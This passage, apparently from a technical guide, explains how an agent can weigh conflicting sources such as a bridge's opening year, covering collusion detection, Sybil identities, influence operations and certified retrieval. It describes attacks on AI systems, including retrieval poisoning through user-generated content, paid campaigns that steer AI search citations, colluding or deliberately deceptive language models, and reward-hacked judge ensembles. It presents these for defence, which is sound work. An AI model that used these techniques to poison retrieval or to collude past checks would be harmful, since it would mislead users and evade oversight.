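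In practice, one strong model has been hard to beat. Kohli's panel was 0.2 points ahead of its best member on one data set and 6.5 and 2.5 points behind on two others. In Chen's test of 15 models on mixed questions, the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have gained more than 4.4 points. The best of four attempts to predict which model to ask captured 9% of that gain. Before paying for more tools, an agent can ask all of them questions with known answers, measure the fraction β that every tool gets wrong, and compare 1 − β with the accuracy of the best tool.

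There are three reasons to keep several sources anyway. First, the agent may not know which one is best. Picking one of the 15 models in the Colombian test at random would score 74.6% on average, almost ten points below their majority vote. Second, an agent that relies on a single source has no protection if someone gains control of it. Third, errors in opposite directions can cancel in numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five small models from different families beat each of its members at order-of-magnitude estimates, but mixed teams didn't beat their strongest member on questions with a single right answer.

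More evidence from the existing sources may also help more than another vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step at which several agents' reasoning diverges and has a model compare the arguments there. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the system recovered the right answer in 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of problems from a competition set. Across four ways of organising the agents, it was about three percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The bridge tools would have to return more than a bare year for this to work.

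### A procedure for choosing the number

The calculations combine into a procedure that an agent, or its designer, can follow for one type of question.

1. Group the channels by common origin. Tools that copy from one another, buy from the same supplier or run the same base model form one group, and each group has one vote.
2. Choose f, the number of groups that might lie.
3. Set the target error rate according to the cost of a wrong answer.
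4. Estimate the groups' accuracy on questions with known answers, and use a cautious figure. The same questions show how often the groups are wrong together.
5. Compute the number of groups from the formula for liars. If errors are correlated across groups, first check that the error floor is below the target.
6. If there are too few groups, look for a more accurate source, or abstain.

Suppose the agent is checking the bridge for a guidebook, where a 5% error rate is acceptable. It learns that T1, T2 and T3 buy their data from the same company. T4 reads old newspapers and T5 is a library database, so the five tools form three groups. Tests on other bridges suggest an accuracy of about 0.8 for each group, and the agent wants to allow for one group whose answers are deliberately false.

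According to the table, nine groups reach 94.4% accuracy, just short of the 95% target, so the agent needs eleven. It has three, and their majority would be right 64% of the time. Without the liar, the agent would need seven groups, and the majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time. If the groups also had an error correlation of 1/6, no number of them would bring the accuracy of a vote on every question to 95%.

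The agent therefore can't count on reaching the target, and the actual replies for this bridge fall short of it. Two groups give 1931 and one gives 1932, and that lead of one makes 1931 80% probable if nobody is lying. To pass 95%, the agent needs a lead of three, or a lead of four if it allows for one liar by discarding a report that supports the leading year.

The agent searches for other origins and finds one, a county archive, which also gives 1931. That year now leads by two, which makes it 94% probable if every group is honest and 80% probable after the agent discards one report. Both figures are below the target, so the agent abstains. It tells the user that three separate origins give 1931 and one gives 1932, and that the 1932 figure came from three tools with the same supplier.

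## Detecting collusion

In the guidebook example, allowing for one lying group lowered the probability that 1931 was correct from 94% to 80%. An agent that could recognise liars would not need that allowance. Liars who work together are the hardest to recognise, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

*Collusion* is deliberate coordination among sources to make a false claim look supported. Copying can happen without collusion, because a website can copy a wrong year in good faith. Sources can also make the same error without any contact if it has a common cause, as with the two historians who relied on the same misleading plaque.

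### One pattern, three explanations

Suppose T1, T2 and T3 date the same 20 bridges. All three give the true year for 16 of them and the same false year for each of the other four. These shared errors could have different causes. T2 and T3 may have loaded T1's file. All three may be language models that learnt the errors from the same web pages. Or a tour company that wants four anniversaries to fall in one summer may have paid all three operators. The claims are identical in each case, so the formula for detecting copiers reports dependence in all of them.

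Real models produce such patterns too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares a Google model, text-unicorn, with Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The companies have stated no direct relationship between the models. One may derive from the other, or they may share training data, but we can't tell which from their answers.

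Knowing why sources share an error helps predict the next one. A copier repeats its original's errors, while a misleading plaque causes errors only about the bridge it hangs on. Colluders choose where to be wrong, so their accuracy on other bridges is weak evidence that they are right about the one they were paid to misreport. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs evidence from outside the claims, such as a planted value that turns up in another source, a photograph of the plaque, or a record of payment.

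### Two worlds that fit the same claims

Suppose ten sources date 100 bridges, and each bridge has two candidate years. Five sources are honest, have an accuracy of 0.9 and err independently. The other five agree on a false history that gives the wrong year for every bridge. They then answer exactly as equally accurate honest sources would if that history were true, so each independently departs from it on about ten bridges.

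The agent sees two groups of five that contradict each other on most bridges. The claims are equally probable whichever group is honest. A method that uses only the claims must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Asking about more bridges doesn't help, because each new bridge adds as much support to the false account as to the true one.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) argues that dishonest raters can behave just like reliable ones but with the items shuffled, so that they praise the wrong items with the same consistency. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a numerical version of this argument, in which half the data are genuine and the other half have the same distribution shifted by a large amount.

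The mirror-image solution in truth discovery arises from the same symmetry, but it is a danger mainly for questions with two possible answers. Colluders can create a second solution however many years are possible, because they only have to agree on one false year.

The argument needs six premises, and each family of methods removes at least one of them.

| Premise | What removes it | What the agent then needs |
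|---|---|---|
| The colluders are at least as numerous as the honest sources | Quorums and fail-prone sets | A justified limit on who may collude |
| Their claims have the same pattern as honest claims | Copy detection | Colluders who leave traces, such as shared slips |
| The agent sees only claims | Messages, internal states or ownership records | Access to them |
| The agent knows no true answers and finds both histories equally plausible | Trusted checks | Some answers it can establish for itself |
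| The agent must give one answer | A short list of answers | A way to choose later |
| Rewards do not affect what the sources claim | Peer prediction | Sources that respond to rewards |

A limit on the number of colluders can rule out one of the two worlds, but, like the quorum bounds, that limit must come from a source other than the votes.

A shared error can be impossible to detect even if nobody is lying. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider several language-model judges that score the same answers. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the judges were unbiased and the answer were two points better. They prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal such a common error, since disagreement shows only the errors that the judges don't share. Detecting a common error requires an outside measure of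 quality or a further assumption about the errors.

### Contradictions, messages and internal states

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without known answers. A source that accepts both "the bridge opened before 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1932 or later" must be wrong about one of them. If two sources each accept both statements, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate of such cases the consistency floor, and prove that it is the highest lower bound on shared false acceptance possible without known answers.

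Corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like a correct pair of answers. Colluders with a coherent story would always answer this way, so their floor would be zero. The test is therefore better at finding careless errors than planned lies. It does make lying harder, since a false opening year must also fit the dates of the contract, the first toll and the opening ceremony.

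Someone who runs all the agents in a group can examine more than their claims. *Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that audits cooperating language-model agents using their conversation logs and regret, which is how far their result falls short of the best possible one. Regret can reveal harm even when the messages look innocent, although incompetence can also cause high regret.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) compares the agents' internal states instead. The paper tests J-PACT, a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion, on four open models. In 99% of the runs where J-PACT detected collusion, it identified the colluding pair "up to its complement", meaning it separated the pair from the other agents but did not establish which side was colluding. Some of the symmetry therefore remains even with access to the models' internals. An agent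 that calls T1 to T5 over a network has no such access, and usually can't read messages between their operators either.

### How many falsifiers it takes

Dong and colleagues tested how well their method for detecting copiers withstands an organised attack. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, five independent and 20 copiers, and added a group of falsifiers. For each targeted item, all the falsifiers gave the same false value, which no other source gave. On the remaining items, one falsifier answered independently. The others copied each answer from it with a fixed probability and otherwise picked a value at random. The researchers added falsifiers until the false values won three times in a row or there were 1,000 falsifiers.

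| Original falsifier's error rate on other items | Share of answers copied | Values to falsify | Falsifiers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | More than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | At most 100 |
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 0% | 80% | 5 | More than 700 |

Plain copiers fail because each additional copy adds almost nothing to the vote. If the method assigns probability 1 to the dependence and uses a copying rate of 0.8, the votes of one original and any number of copiers total 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, which never exceeds 1.25.

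Falsifiers can defeat this defence by copying only half the time and answering at random otherwise. Two such falsifiers agree on only about a quarter of the untargeted items, and each disagreement is evidence against copying. They therefore look independent, and their votes for the false value count almost in full. The random answers lower their accuracy, but a source that is often wrong can still have a positive weight when there are many possible false values. The discount for copying probably helped the attackers too, because most of the 25 ordinary sources were copiers and lost much of their voting weight.

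Four falsifiers were enough to change the target value when the original was right about everything except the target. Shared true values are weak evidence of copying, and the group shared only one false value. With five targets, the shared false values were much stronger evidence. But a group of at most 100 falsifiers that copied half the time could change 50 values, which Dong and colleagues describe as something to improve.

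The four accurate falsifiers succeeded because truth discovery needs to let a few accurate, independent sources overrule many careless ones, and the falsifiers passed for such a minority. The numbers come from one artificial set of sources, so an agent shouldn't assume that three attackers are harmless because four were needed here.

### Earning weight before lying

An attacker can also build up a good record on purpose. In the Bayesian vote with ten false years, a source with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 2.71, and one with an accuracy of 0.99 has a weight of 6.90. Two attackers who have each answered 99% of past questions correctly have a combined weight of 13.80, enough to outvote five honest sources with an accuracy of 0.6, whose combined weight is 13.54.

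*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) models malicious workers who, like normal ones, receive weights from truth discovery, and compares the combined values before and after an attack. An attacker generally does best by agreeing with the majority where a lie would fail anyway and lying where the vote is close. Its average accuracy then stays high, so truth discovery gives it more weight, which increases its influence over the close votes.

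An agent can limit the damage by capping every source's weight. With a cap of 4.50, which is the weight of a source with an accuracy of 0.9, the two attackers would have a combined weight of 9.00 and the five honest sources would win. The cap also reduces the influence of honest sources that really are 99% accurate.

### Trusted checks against liars

A trusted check gives the agent a true answer with which to compare a source's claim. If a source lies on a share q of all items, k randomly chosen checks catch at least one lie with probability

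1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Share of items on which the source lies | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small q, the number of checks is close to 3/q. The formula holds only if the checks are a random sample of the items the source might lie about and the source can't tell them from ordinary questions. Famous bridges make poor checks because a liar can guess that someone will verify them.

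The formula also assumes that a single wrong answer proves a lie, which holds only if the source never makes honest mistakes. If honest sources are wrong 10% of the time, a source that also lies on 2% of items is wrong 11.8% of the time. Telling those two error rates apart, with a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction, takes about 3,200 checks instead of 149.

Random checks rarely catch a source that lies only about the decisive item. If that item is one of 10,000, 149 random checks include it about 1.5% of the time. If the agent could check the decisive item itself, it wouldn't need the source. The agent can improve its chances by concentrating its checks where the source would gain from lying. If the tour company profits from anniversaries in one county, the agent should check that county's bridges, where the share of lies may be 10% instead of 0.1%.

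Checks are a weak defence against a single lie, but they work much better against colluders who maintain a complete false history. In the example with two groups of five, the histories differ on every bridge. If a source from one group passes one check, the odds that its group is the honest one become 9 to 1, and if it passes three, they become 729 to 1.

### A few judgements in place of an honest majority

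Steinhardt and colleagues show that a small number of trusted judgements can replace the assumption that most sources are honest. In their setting, n people rate n items, and a manager wants to find the best items. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

The reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a cluster containing at least a share α of all raters. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five if a fifth of the raters are reliable. The manager rates a few random items, compares these ratings with each cluster, and picks the cluster that matches best.

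Each person rates only a few items, so two raters seldom have any in common. The method therefore estimates all raters' missing ratings together, on the basis that reliable raters should rate items similarly. It also makes every rater favour the same number of items. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

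Let β be the share of items the manager wants to select and ε the acceptable loss of average quality. The method succeeds with 99% probability if the number of ratings per person is at least proportional to

1/(βα³ε⁴)

and the manager's own ratings are at least proportional to

ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

Neither number depends on n, so the manager's work doesn't grow with the crowd. The proof has four conditions:

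- the reliable raters make independent errors
- they broadly agree with the manager about which items are better
- the manager assigns items to raters at random
- the manager's own ratings come last, so that nobody can adapt to them.

The manager's ratings may be noisy, as long as they are right on average.

If half the raters are reliable and both β and ε are 0.1, the first expression comes to 800,000 and the second, the manager's share, to about 5,300, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the first figure is probably higher than necessary, but that the manager's share is close to the minimum. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that an honest majority isn't essential. It guarantees only the average quality of the selected items, so one decisive item can still be wrong.

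An agent can apply the idea on a small scale by grouping tools that agree and testing each group on a few bridges it has dated itself. If it can't check anything, it can return a list of candidate answers. Charikar and colleagues study methods that do this and ensure that at least one candidate is close to the truth, even when most of the data are false. They estimate that choosing among m candidates later requires a number of trusted data points proportional to log m. The chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only lists of low accuracy.

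### Rewarding informative agreement

Peer prediction tries to make honesty pay when nobody can check the answers. It rewards a source if its answer helps to predict what another source will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it sees another's. The second participant's score is

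ln P(answer | other answer) − ln P(answer).

Suppose the expert gives T4's answer a probability of 0.4, and raises it to 0.8 after reading T5's answer. T5 scores ln 2, or 0.69. If the probability falls to 0.2 instead, T5 scores −0.69. If every tool always answers 1900, the expert can predict this without reading any answers, so the tools all score zero even though they agree.

The classical guarantee requires everyone, including the experts, to start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, provided that there are many participants and experts, with beliefs drawn from the same population. Both results concern a participant who lies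 alone.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* why groups are harder to deal with. Students who grade each other's essays can all base their marks on length, which takes no effort to see and varies from essay to essay. Their marks then predict one another well but carry little information about quality. Gao et al. prove that no general method that uses only the reports can guarantee that honest effort always earns the highest reward. The tools in the bridge example could coordinate the same way by all returning the first year in the search results.

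If some trusted reports are available, Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. It rewards a participant for matching the trusted report when there is one and pays a fixed amount otherwise. Honest effort is then each participant's best choice, whatever the others do. The scheme needed fewer trusted reports than combining trusted reports with any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of.

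#### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. In separate tests, they compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model one question at a time. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models, so a single score is weak evidence that one source is lying.

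The method did better on reasoning than on facts. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematics subjects, but at −0.56 across general-knowledge subjects. The opening year of a bridge is closer to general knowledge.

The researchers also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much weaker expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants still scored better when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. The deceivers were copies of one model instructed to deceive, which is a milder test than using a group that agrees on a story in advance. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem.

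*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) deals with people who agree because they all asked the same language model. The method asks that model the same questions, then compares workers only on questions to which the model gave the same answer. A worker gains a point for agreeing with another worker on one question and loses a point if their answer matches the other worker's answer to a different question. Workers who only pass on the model's answers match equally often in both comparisons, so their average score is close to zero. A positive score shows that two workers share information that the model did not supply.

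The researchers tested the method on real labelling data to which they had added simulated cheaters. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scored above a randomly chosen cheater. When workers compared pairs of AI answers, this probability was 0.85 for the full method, 0.70 for the same method without the model's answers, and 0.68 for Dawid and Skene's method. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, using the model's answers raised the probability by only 0.01 or 0.02.

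The method works only if, after accounting for the model's answers, honest workers have more in common with one another than cheaters have with them or with each other. This condition generally held when the researchers sampled the same model that the cheaters used, but often failed when they sampled a different one. The method also covers only lazy cheating, such as answering some questions honestly and copying the rest. Detecting a worker who finds the right answer and then decides whether to lie may require many verified answers.

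These methods are most useful to an agent that can pay or train its sources. An independent website earns nothing from the agent's scores, so it has no reason to respond to them. The agent can still borrow the idea of Zhang and colleagues' comparison. If it suspects that T1, T2 and T3 all relay one model's answers, it can query that model directly and check whether the tools agree on anything that isn't in its answers.

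### When honest sources look like colluders

Honest sources also agree with each other, especially the most accurate ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. The models that Manrique and colleagues tested on Colombian law usually chose the same wrong option, which the researchers attribute to wrong answers that look attractive. A rule that treated unusual agreement as proof of collusion would therefore flag many of the most accurate sources.

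Scientific conferences face collusion rings, in which reviewers arrange to review each other's papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) added simulated rings to two datasets of reviewers' requests to review particular papers. Honest reviewers in the same field also request each other's papers, so dense groups of mutual requests occur without collusion.

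When ten colluders asked to review all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped only partly with the true ring. On average, people in both groups made up 31% of the people in either. At that overlap, if the algorithm names ten people, fewer than five are colluders. Rings that no algorithm detected could still get their members assigned to as many as 30% of the ring's papers in one data set and 24% in the other. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that detection needs other evidence, such as how well each paper matches the reviewer's own work, and warn that a false accusation can damage a reputation.

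When collusion is rare, a test for it can produce more false accusations than true ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 pairs of sources collude, and a test flags 90% of the colluding pairs and 5% of the honest ones. It flags nine colluding pairs and about 50 honest ones.

An agent loses evidence when it mistakes independent sources for colluding ones. If five honest, independent sources each have an accuracy of 0.9, their majority is wrong on about 0.9% of questions with two possible answers. Treating them as a ring with a single vote raises the error rate to 10%. An attacker can also exploit the penalty for apparent collusion. If T3 deliberately repeats T4's known mistakes, the two will look dependent, and the next vote may discount T4.

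Shared false values justify counting a group of tools as one source, whether its members copied, relied on the same plaque or conspired, but excluding the group or accusing its operators requires evidence of intent. T1, T2 and T3 buy their data from the same company, which explains their agreement on 1932 without collusion. The agent should therefore count them as one source and tell the user why.

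## Where the guarantees fail on the open web

The agent could count T1, T2 and T3 as one source because it had learnt that the same company supplied all three. A web search rarely reveals whether the pages it returns share a source. The guarantees described so far assume a fixed list of sources and a known limit on how many are faulty. Depending on the method, they also assume that sources err independently, that the agent can tell when two claims match, that the claims it sees are an unbiased selection, and that the true value does not change. Each assumption is less likely to hold on the open web than with five known tools.

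### A list that anyone can extend

Someone who wants a false year to win a vote among five fixed tools has to control at least three of them. On the web, adding new sources is easier than taking over existing ones. *Sybil identities* are multiple sources that appear separate but are created and run by one party. The name comes from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*.

Douceur considered a computer that deals with strangers over a network, with no authority to vouch for them. The computer sees only identities, such as cryptographic keys, and can't see who is behind them. Two identities can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

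- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ parties.
- If the tests take place at different times, one party can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same resources for each test.
- If the computer accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q faulty parties can get any number of false identities accepted. Fewer are enough if they have more resources.
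- If honest parties don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest faulty party can pass as several. With 30 honest parties and a requirement of three vouchers, it can pass as ten.

These limits have close parallels on the web. If an agent phoned the editors of ten websites one after another, it might reach the same person ten times. An agent that trusted any site that three trusted sites linked to would have no protection once an attacker owned three trusted sites.

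Because one party can run many sites, a limit on the fraction of faulty parties may not hold for the fraction of faulty sites. If one in eleven parties is dishonest, and each dishonest party runs ten sites while each honest party runs one, half the sites are dishonest.

Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority that ensures each party has only one identity. The domain name system makes impersonation harder by giving each name to a single holder, but it isn't such an authority, because a holder can register hundreds of names.

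The limit f is also harder to justify for web pages than for processors, which have records of past failures. The number of false pages about a bridge depends on what someone would gain from them, and it can grow once agents start to rely on such pages.

### One operation counted as many

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that used invented journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found seven false journalists and almost 100 articles "published or syndicated" under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets. Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) reports that one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper, and that similar articles under that name appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor.

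The operation's size depends on what an agent counts. The last column gives the quorum bound for a single reader, 2f + 1, calculated as if everything the operation published supported one false claim.

| What the agent counts | Number the operation controlled | Sources needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Almost 100 | About 200 |
| Outlets that carried them | About 12 | 25 |
| Journalists | 7 | 15 |
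| Parties | 1 | 3 |

The articles appeared over 15 months and can't all have addressed the same question, so the upper rows overstate the danger for any single claim. But they show why f is of little use to the agent until it knows what f counts.

The false identities belonged to the writers, and outlets with their own readers published the articles, so accepting only established outlets would not have solved the problem. An agent that reads only the articles would also miss much of the evidence. OpenAI could see the ChatGPT accounts involved, X's data linked the Hoskins account to an app for West Asia, and Instagram's data placed it in Iran.

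A Russian operation that OpenAI reported at the same time would have been even harder to detect from its output. It ran a think tank in Latin America whose employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. They seem to have written most of the think tank's original content themselves, so a test for copying would have found little. If an agent had asked them whether they were independent, they could have said yes in good faith.

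Publishers can have the same difficulty. In *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (2026), Waugh describes sites that took down work by writers whose existence they could not confirm.

Some operators also plan to own the outlets. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks, intended to influence search engines and chatbots. An agent that found the same claim in an encyclopedia, a newspaper and a research institute would normally treat the variety as evidence for the claim. The files are better evidence of intent than of success, because these are plans and an agency has reason to exaggerate its reach to its clients.

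### Separate publishers, shared origins

Honest publishers also repeat each other. A news agency sells one report to many newspapers, and each prints it under its own name. Suppose ten newspapers print an agency report that the bridge opened in 1932. If the agency is right 80% of the time and there are only two candidate years, the report gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of 1932. An agent that treats the newspapers as ten independent sources multiplies ten 4s together and gets odds of about a million to one.

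A chain of accurate copies can also turn a true report into a false one. In December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. In September 2008, Google News found the story in another newspaper's online archive, on a page that did not show the original date, and listed it as new. An investment research firm then put a summary on Bloomberg's financial network. United's share price fell from about $12 to $3 before the exchange halted trading, and it recovered most of the loss after the correction. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al.) cites the episode as an example of false information spreading between sources. A vote among the newspaper's site, Google News and Bloomberg would not have caught the error, because all three carried the same story.

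Sources can also copy each other in a circle. In February 2009, an anonymous editor of the German Wikipedia added a false "Wilhelm" to the many first names of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, who was about to become economics minister. Newspapers and news sites repeated it, and Wikipedia's editors then cited one of those reports as evidence for the name. An agent that followed the citation would have found a respectable publication and might have stopped there. To trace the name back to Wikipedia, it would have needed the dates of both the edit and the news report.

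Sources can also depend on each other by disagreeing. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of a film reviewer who always contradicts another reviewer. The contrarian's rating cancels the other's in an average and adds no information about the film. A partisan website can likewise reject whatever its rival publishes. A method that detects dependence only from agreement will treat such sources as independent.

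#### Pages written by language models

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The estimate corrects for the detector's substantial errors. The detector's uncorrected figures were far higher than the corrected estimates, even for the years before commercial language models existed.

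If 24% of pages contain such text, ten pages picked at random will include at least two such pages 73% of the time. Search results are not a random sample, so the real figure could be higher or lower. A page written with a model's help can still be accurate, for example if someone used the model only to correct the grammar of an article based on archive research. But models share many errors, as the measured correlations between them showed. Two website owners who ask different models about the same bridge may publish the same wrong year without ever seeing each other's pages, and their citations may not reveal the connection.

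#### Search tools with a common index

Adding a second search tool doesn't always give the agent an independent view of the web, because few companies maintain a large index of their own. DuckDuckGo has long taken most of its ordinary web links from Bing, and Startpage takes its results from Google. If T1 and T2 share a supplier, a page missing from the supplier's index is missing from both. The second tool can still help if it ranks the results differently and so brings up other pages.

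### Ranking decides which pages get a vote

A vote among search results counts only the pages that the search engine ranked near the top. Suppose 80% of all pages about the bridge correctly give 1931 and 20% give 1932, but a page with 1932 is five times as likely to reach the top ten. The expected ratio of 1931 to 1932 in the results is then 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 5, so on average about 56% of the results give 1932. Reading more results doesn't correct this if the ranking favours pages with 1932 throughout.

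The Bayesian vote assumes that the chance of seeing a claim doesn't depend on its content. The agent can break this assumption by how it words a search. A search for "bridge opened 1932" favours pages that contain that year, so a search meant to confirm an answer is likely to find support for it even when most pages disagree. A query that leaves out the year avoids this particular bias.

People can deliberately influence which sources are selected through generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI search systems retrieve and cite it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) summarises earlier work in which authoritative language, quotations and statistics, all of which a false page can contain, affected whether a page appeared in generated answers. It also cites Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that about 30% of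 the citations in answers to political questions came from user-generated content, meaning pages on platforms where the public can post.

*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that publishes promotional articles on such platforms for paying clients. It attributes to this network between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages cited by nine AI search engines from the US and China, depending on how strict the attribution is. On eight of the engines, the network's clients appeared in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading companies in the same categories.

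The 52% doesn't isolate the network's effect, because some clients would have appeared without any promotion. Companies are also more likely to pay for recommendations, such as a place in a list of good clinics, than to change facts such as a bridge's opening year. But an agent that treats each cited page as a separate recommendation could count one paid campaign many times. Tang and colleagues conclude that checking page content is not enough and that defences need information about accounts and platforms. The platforms hold most of that information, so an agent has little chance of collecting it alone.

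These selection effects are more serious because language-model agents often adopt a false search result even when they knew the right answer beforehand.

### Deciding whether two claims match

The tools in the bridge example return a year, but a web page might state that the mayor "inaugurated the crossing in the autumn of 1931" or that the bridge "has carried traffic since the early thirties". The first statement supports 1931 if inauguration and opening mean the same thing. The second is compatible with both years, so it should not count for either.

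An agent that compares text too literally splits the votes for one answer among its different wordings. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, point out that "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest" are all valid answers to a question about the highest mountain. If the agent matches too loosely, it combines votes for different answers, for example by counting a completion date as an opening date.

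Extraction can also make claims from independent pages dependent, because one language model usually reads all the pages. Suppose several authors have each written that the bridge "opened to traffic in March 1932 after a ceremony in November 1931". A model that always takes the first date in a sentence records 1932 for every page, and one that always takes the ceremony date records 1931. In both cases, the agreement comes partly from the model. Storing the original sentence with each extracted year lets the agent, or a person, find such errors later.

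### Values and sources that change

Berti-Equille and colleagues use three sources that list where researchers work to illustrate the problem of changing facts. For a researcher named Dong, the first source lists the University of Washington in 2002, Google in 2006 and AT&T in 2007. The second has no entry after Google, and the third lists only the University of Washington, recorded in 2003. Someone who reads only the latest entry in each source sees three conflicting employers. Read with their dates, the entries fit a single career, and the second and third sources are merely out of date.

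Old values can also make the test for copying flag independent sources, because sources that were right years ago and never updated share the same false values. With the settings used earlier, three shared false values multiply the odds of copying by about 65,000, but that figure is meaningless if the values are the former lane counts of bridges that engineers have since widened. The test can also miss real copiers. Berti-Equille and colleagues note that a copier may update in batches or fail to copy deletions, so it differs from its original and looks independent.

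Deletions matter because publishers sometimes use them to withdraw claims. In August 2008, Bloomberg accidentally published an obituary of Steve Jobs, who was alive, and sent it to thousands of corporate clients before retracting it. Any client that had stored the text would still have had a copy, with nothing in it to show that it was an error. When a source retracts a claim, the agent should stop counting the votes of pages that took the claim from that source.

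Sources also change over time. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that Brown Brothers Media bought legitimate news sites and filled them with AI text, fake writers and plagiarism. The owners say their sites get 50 million page views a month. An agent that had found one of these sites accurate before the sale would have kept trusting it under the new owner. Sites that were once independent would also now share an owner, although their names and addresses had stayed the same. The agent therefore needs to store the date and the owner with each accuracy estimate, and restart the estimate when the owner changes.

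### Facts with only one origin

Some facts have only one possible source. If the bridge authority's annual report is the only surviving record of the opening, every later book, website and database that gives the year got it from that report, directly or indirectly. As with several tools that read the same page, the answer can't be more reliable than the report.

Sometimes the origin's statement settles the fact. A stock exchange's official closing price is whatever the exchange announces, so an agent that reads the announcement correctly needs no other source. In other cases, the origin can be wrong because it only reports something that happened independently of it, as the annual report does. For example, hundreds of news articles may repeat a company's statement of how many people use its product, but all of them depend on the company's own count.

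The agent can make progress on the second kind only by finding evidence with a different origin. A dated photograph of cars on the bridge or a ledger of toll payments from 1931 would help, because neither depends on the annual report. If the agent can't find such evidence, it should give an honest answer that includes the origin of the claim, such as "1931, according to the bridge authority".

### What certified retrieval guarantees

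Some retrieval systems have proven guarantees that hold even if an attacker controls part of the search results. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) was the first to have such a guarantee for free-text answers.

An ordinary retrieval system gives the model all the pages together, so one malicious page can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each page separately. One version then extracts keywords from each answer and keeps only those that appear in enough answers. The model writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the pages again.

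Suppose ten pages about the bridge give an answer and an attacker controls one of them. For short answers, the threshold is a fifth of the number of answers, up to three, so here a keyword needs two votes to be kept. If only the attacker's page gives 1950, that year is dropped. But if one honest page has misprinted the year as 1932, the attacker can give 1932 a second vote and keep it in the final list beside 1931. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues work out every list of keywords that an attacker could produce this way and check that the model answers correctly from all of them.

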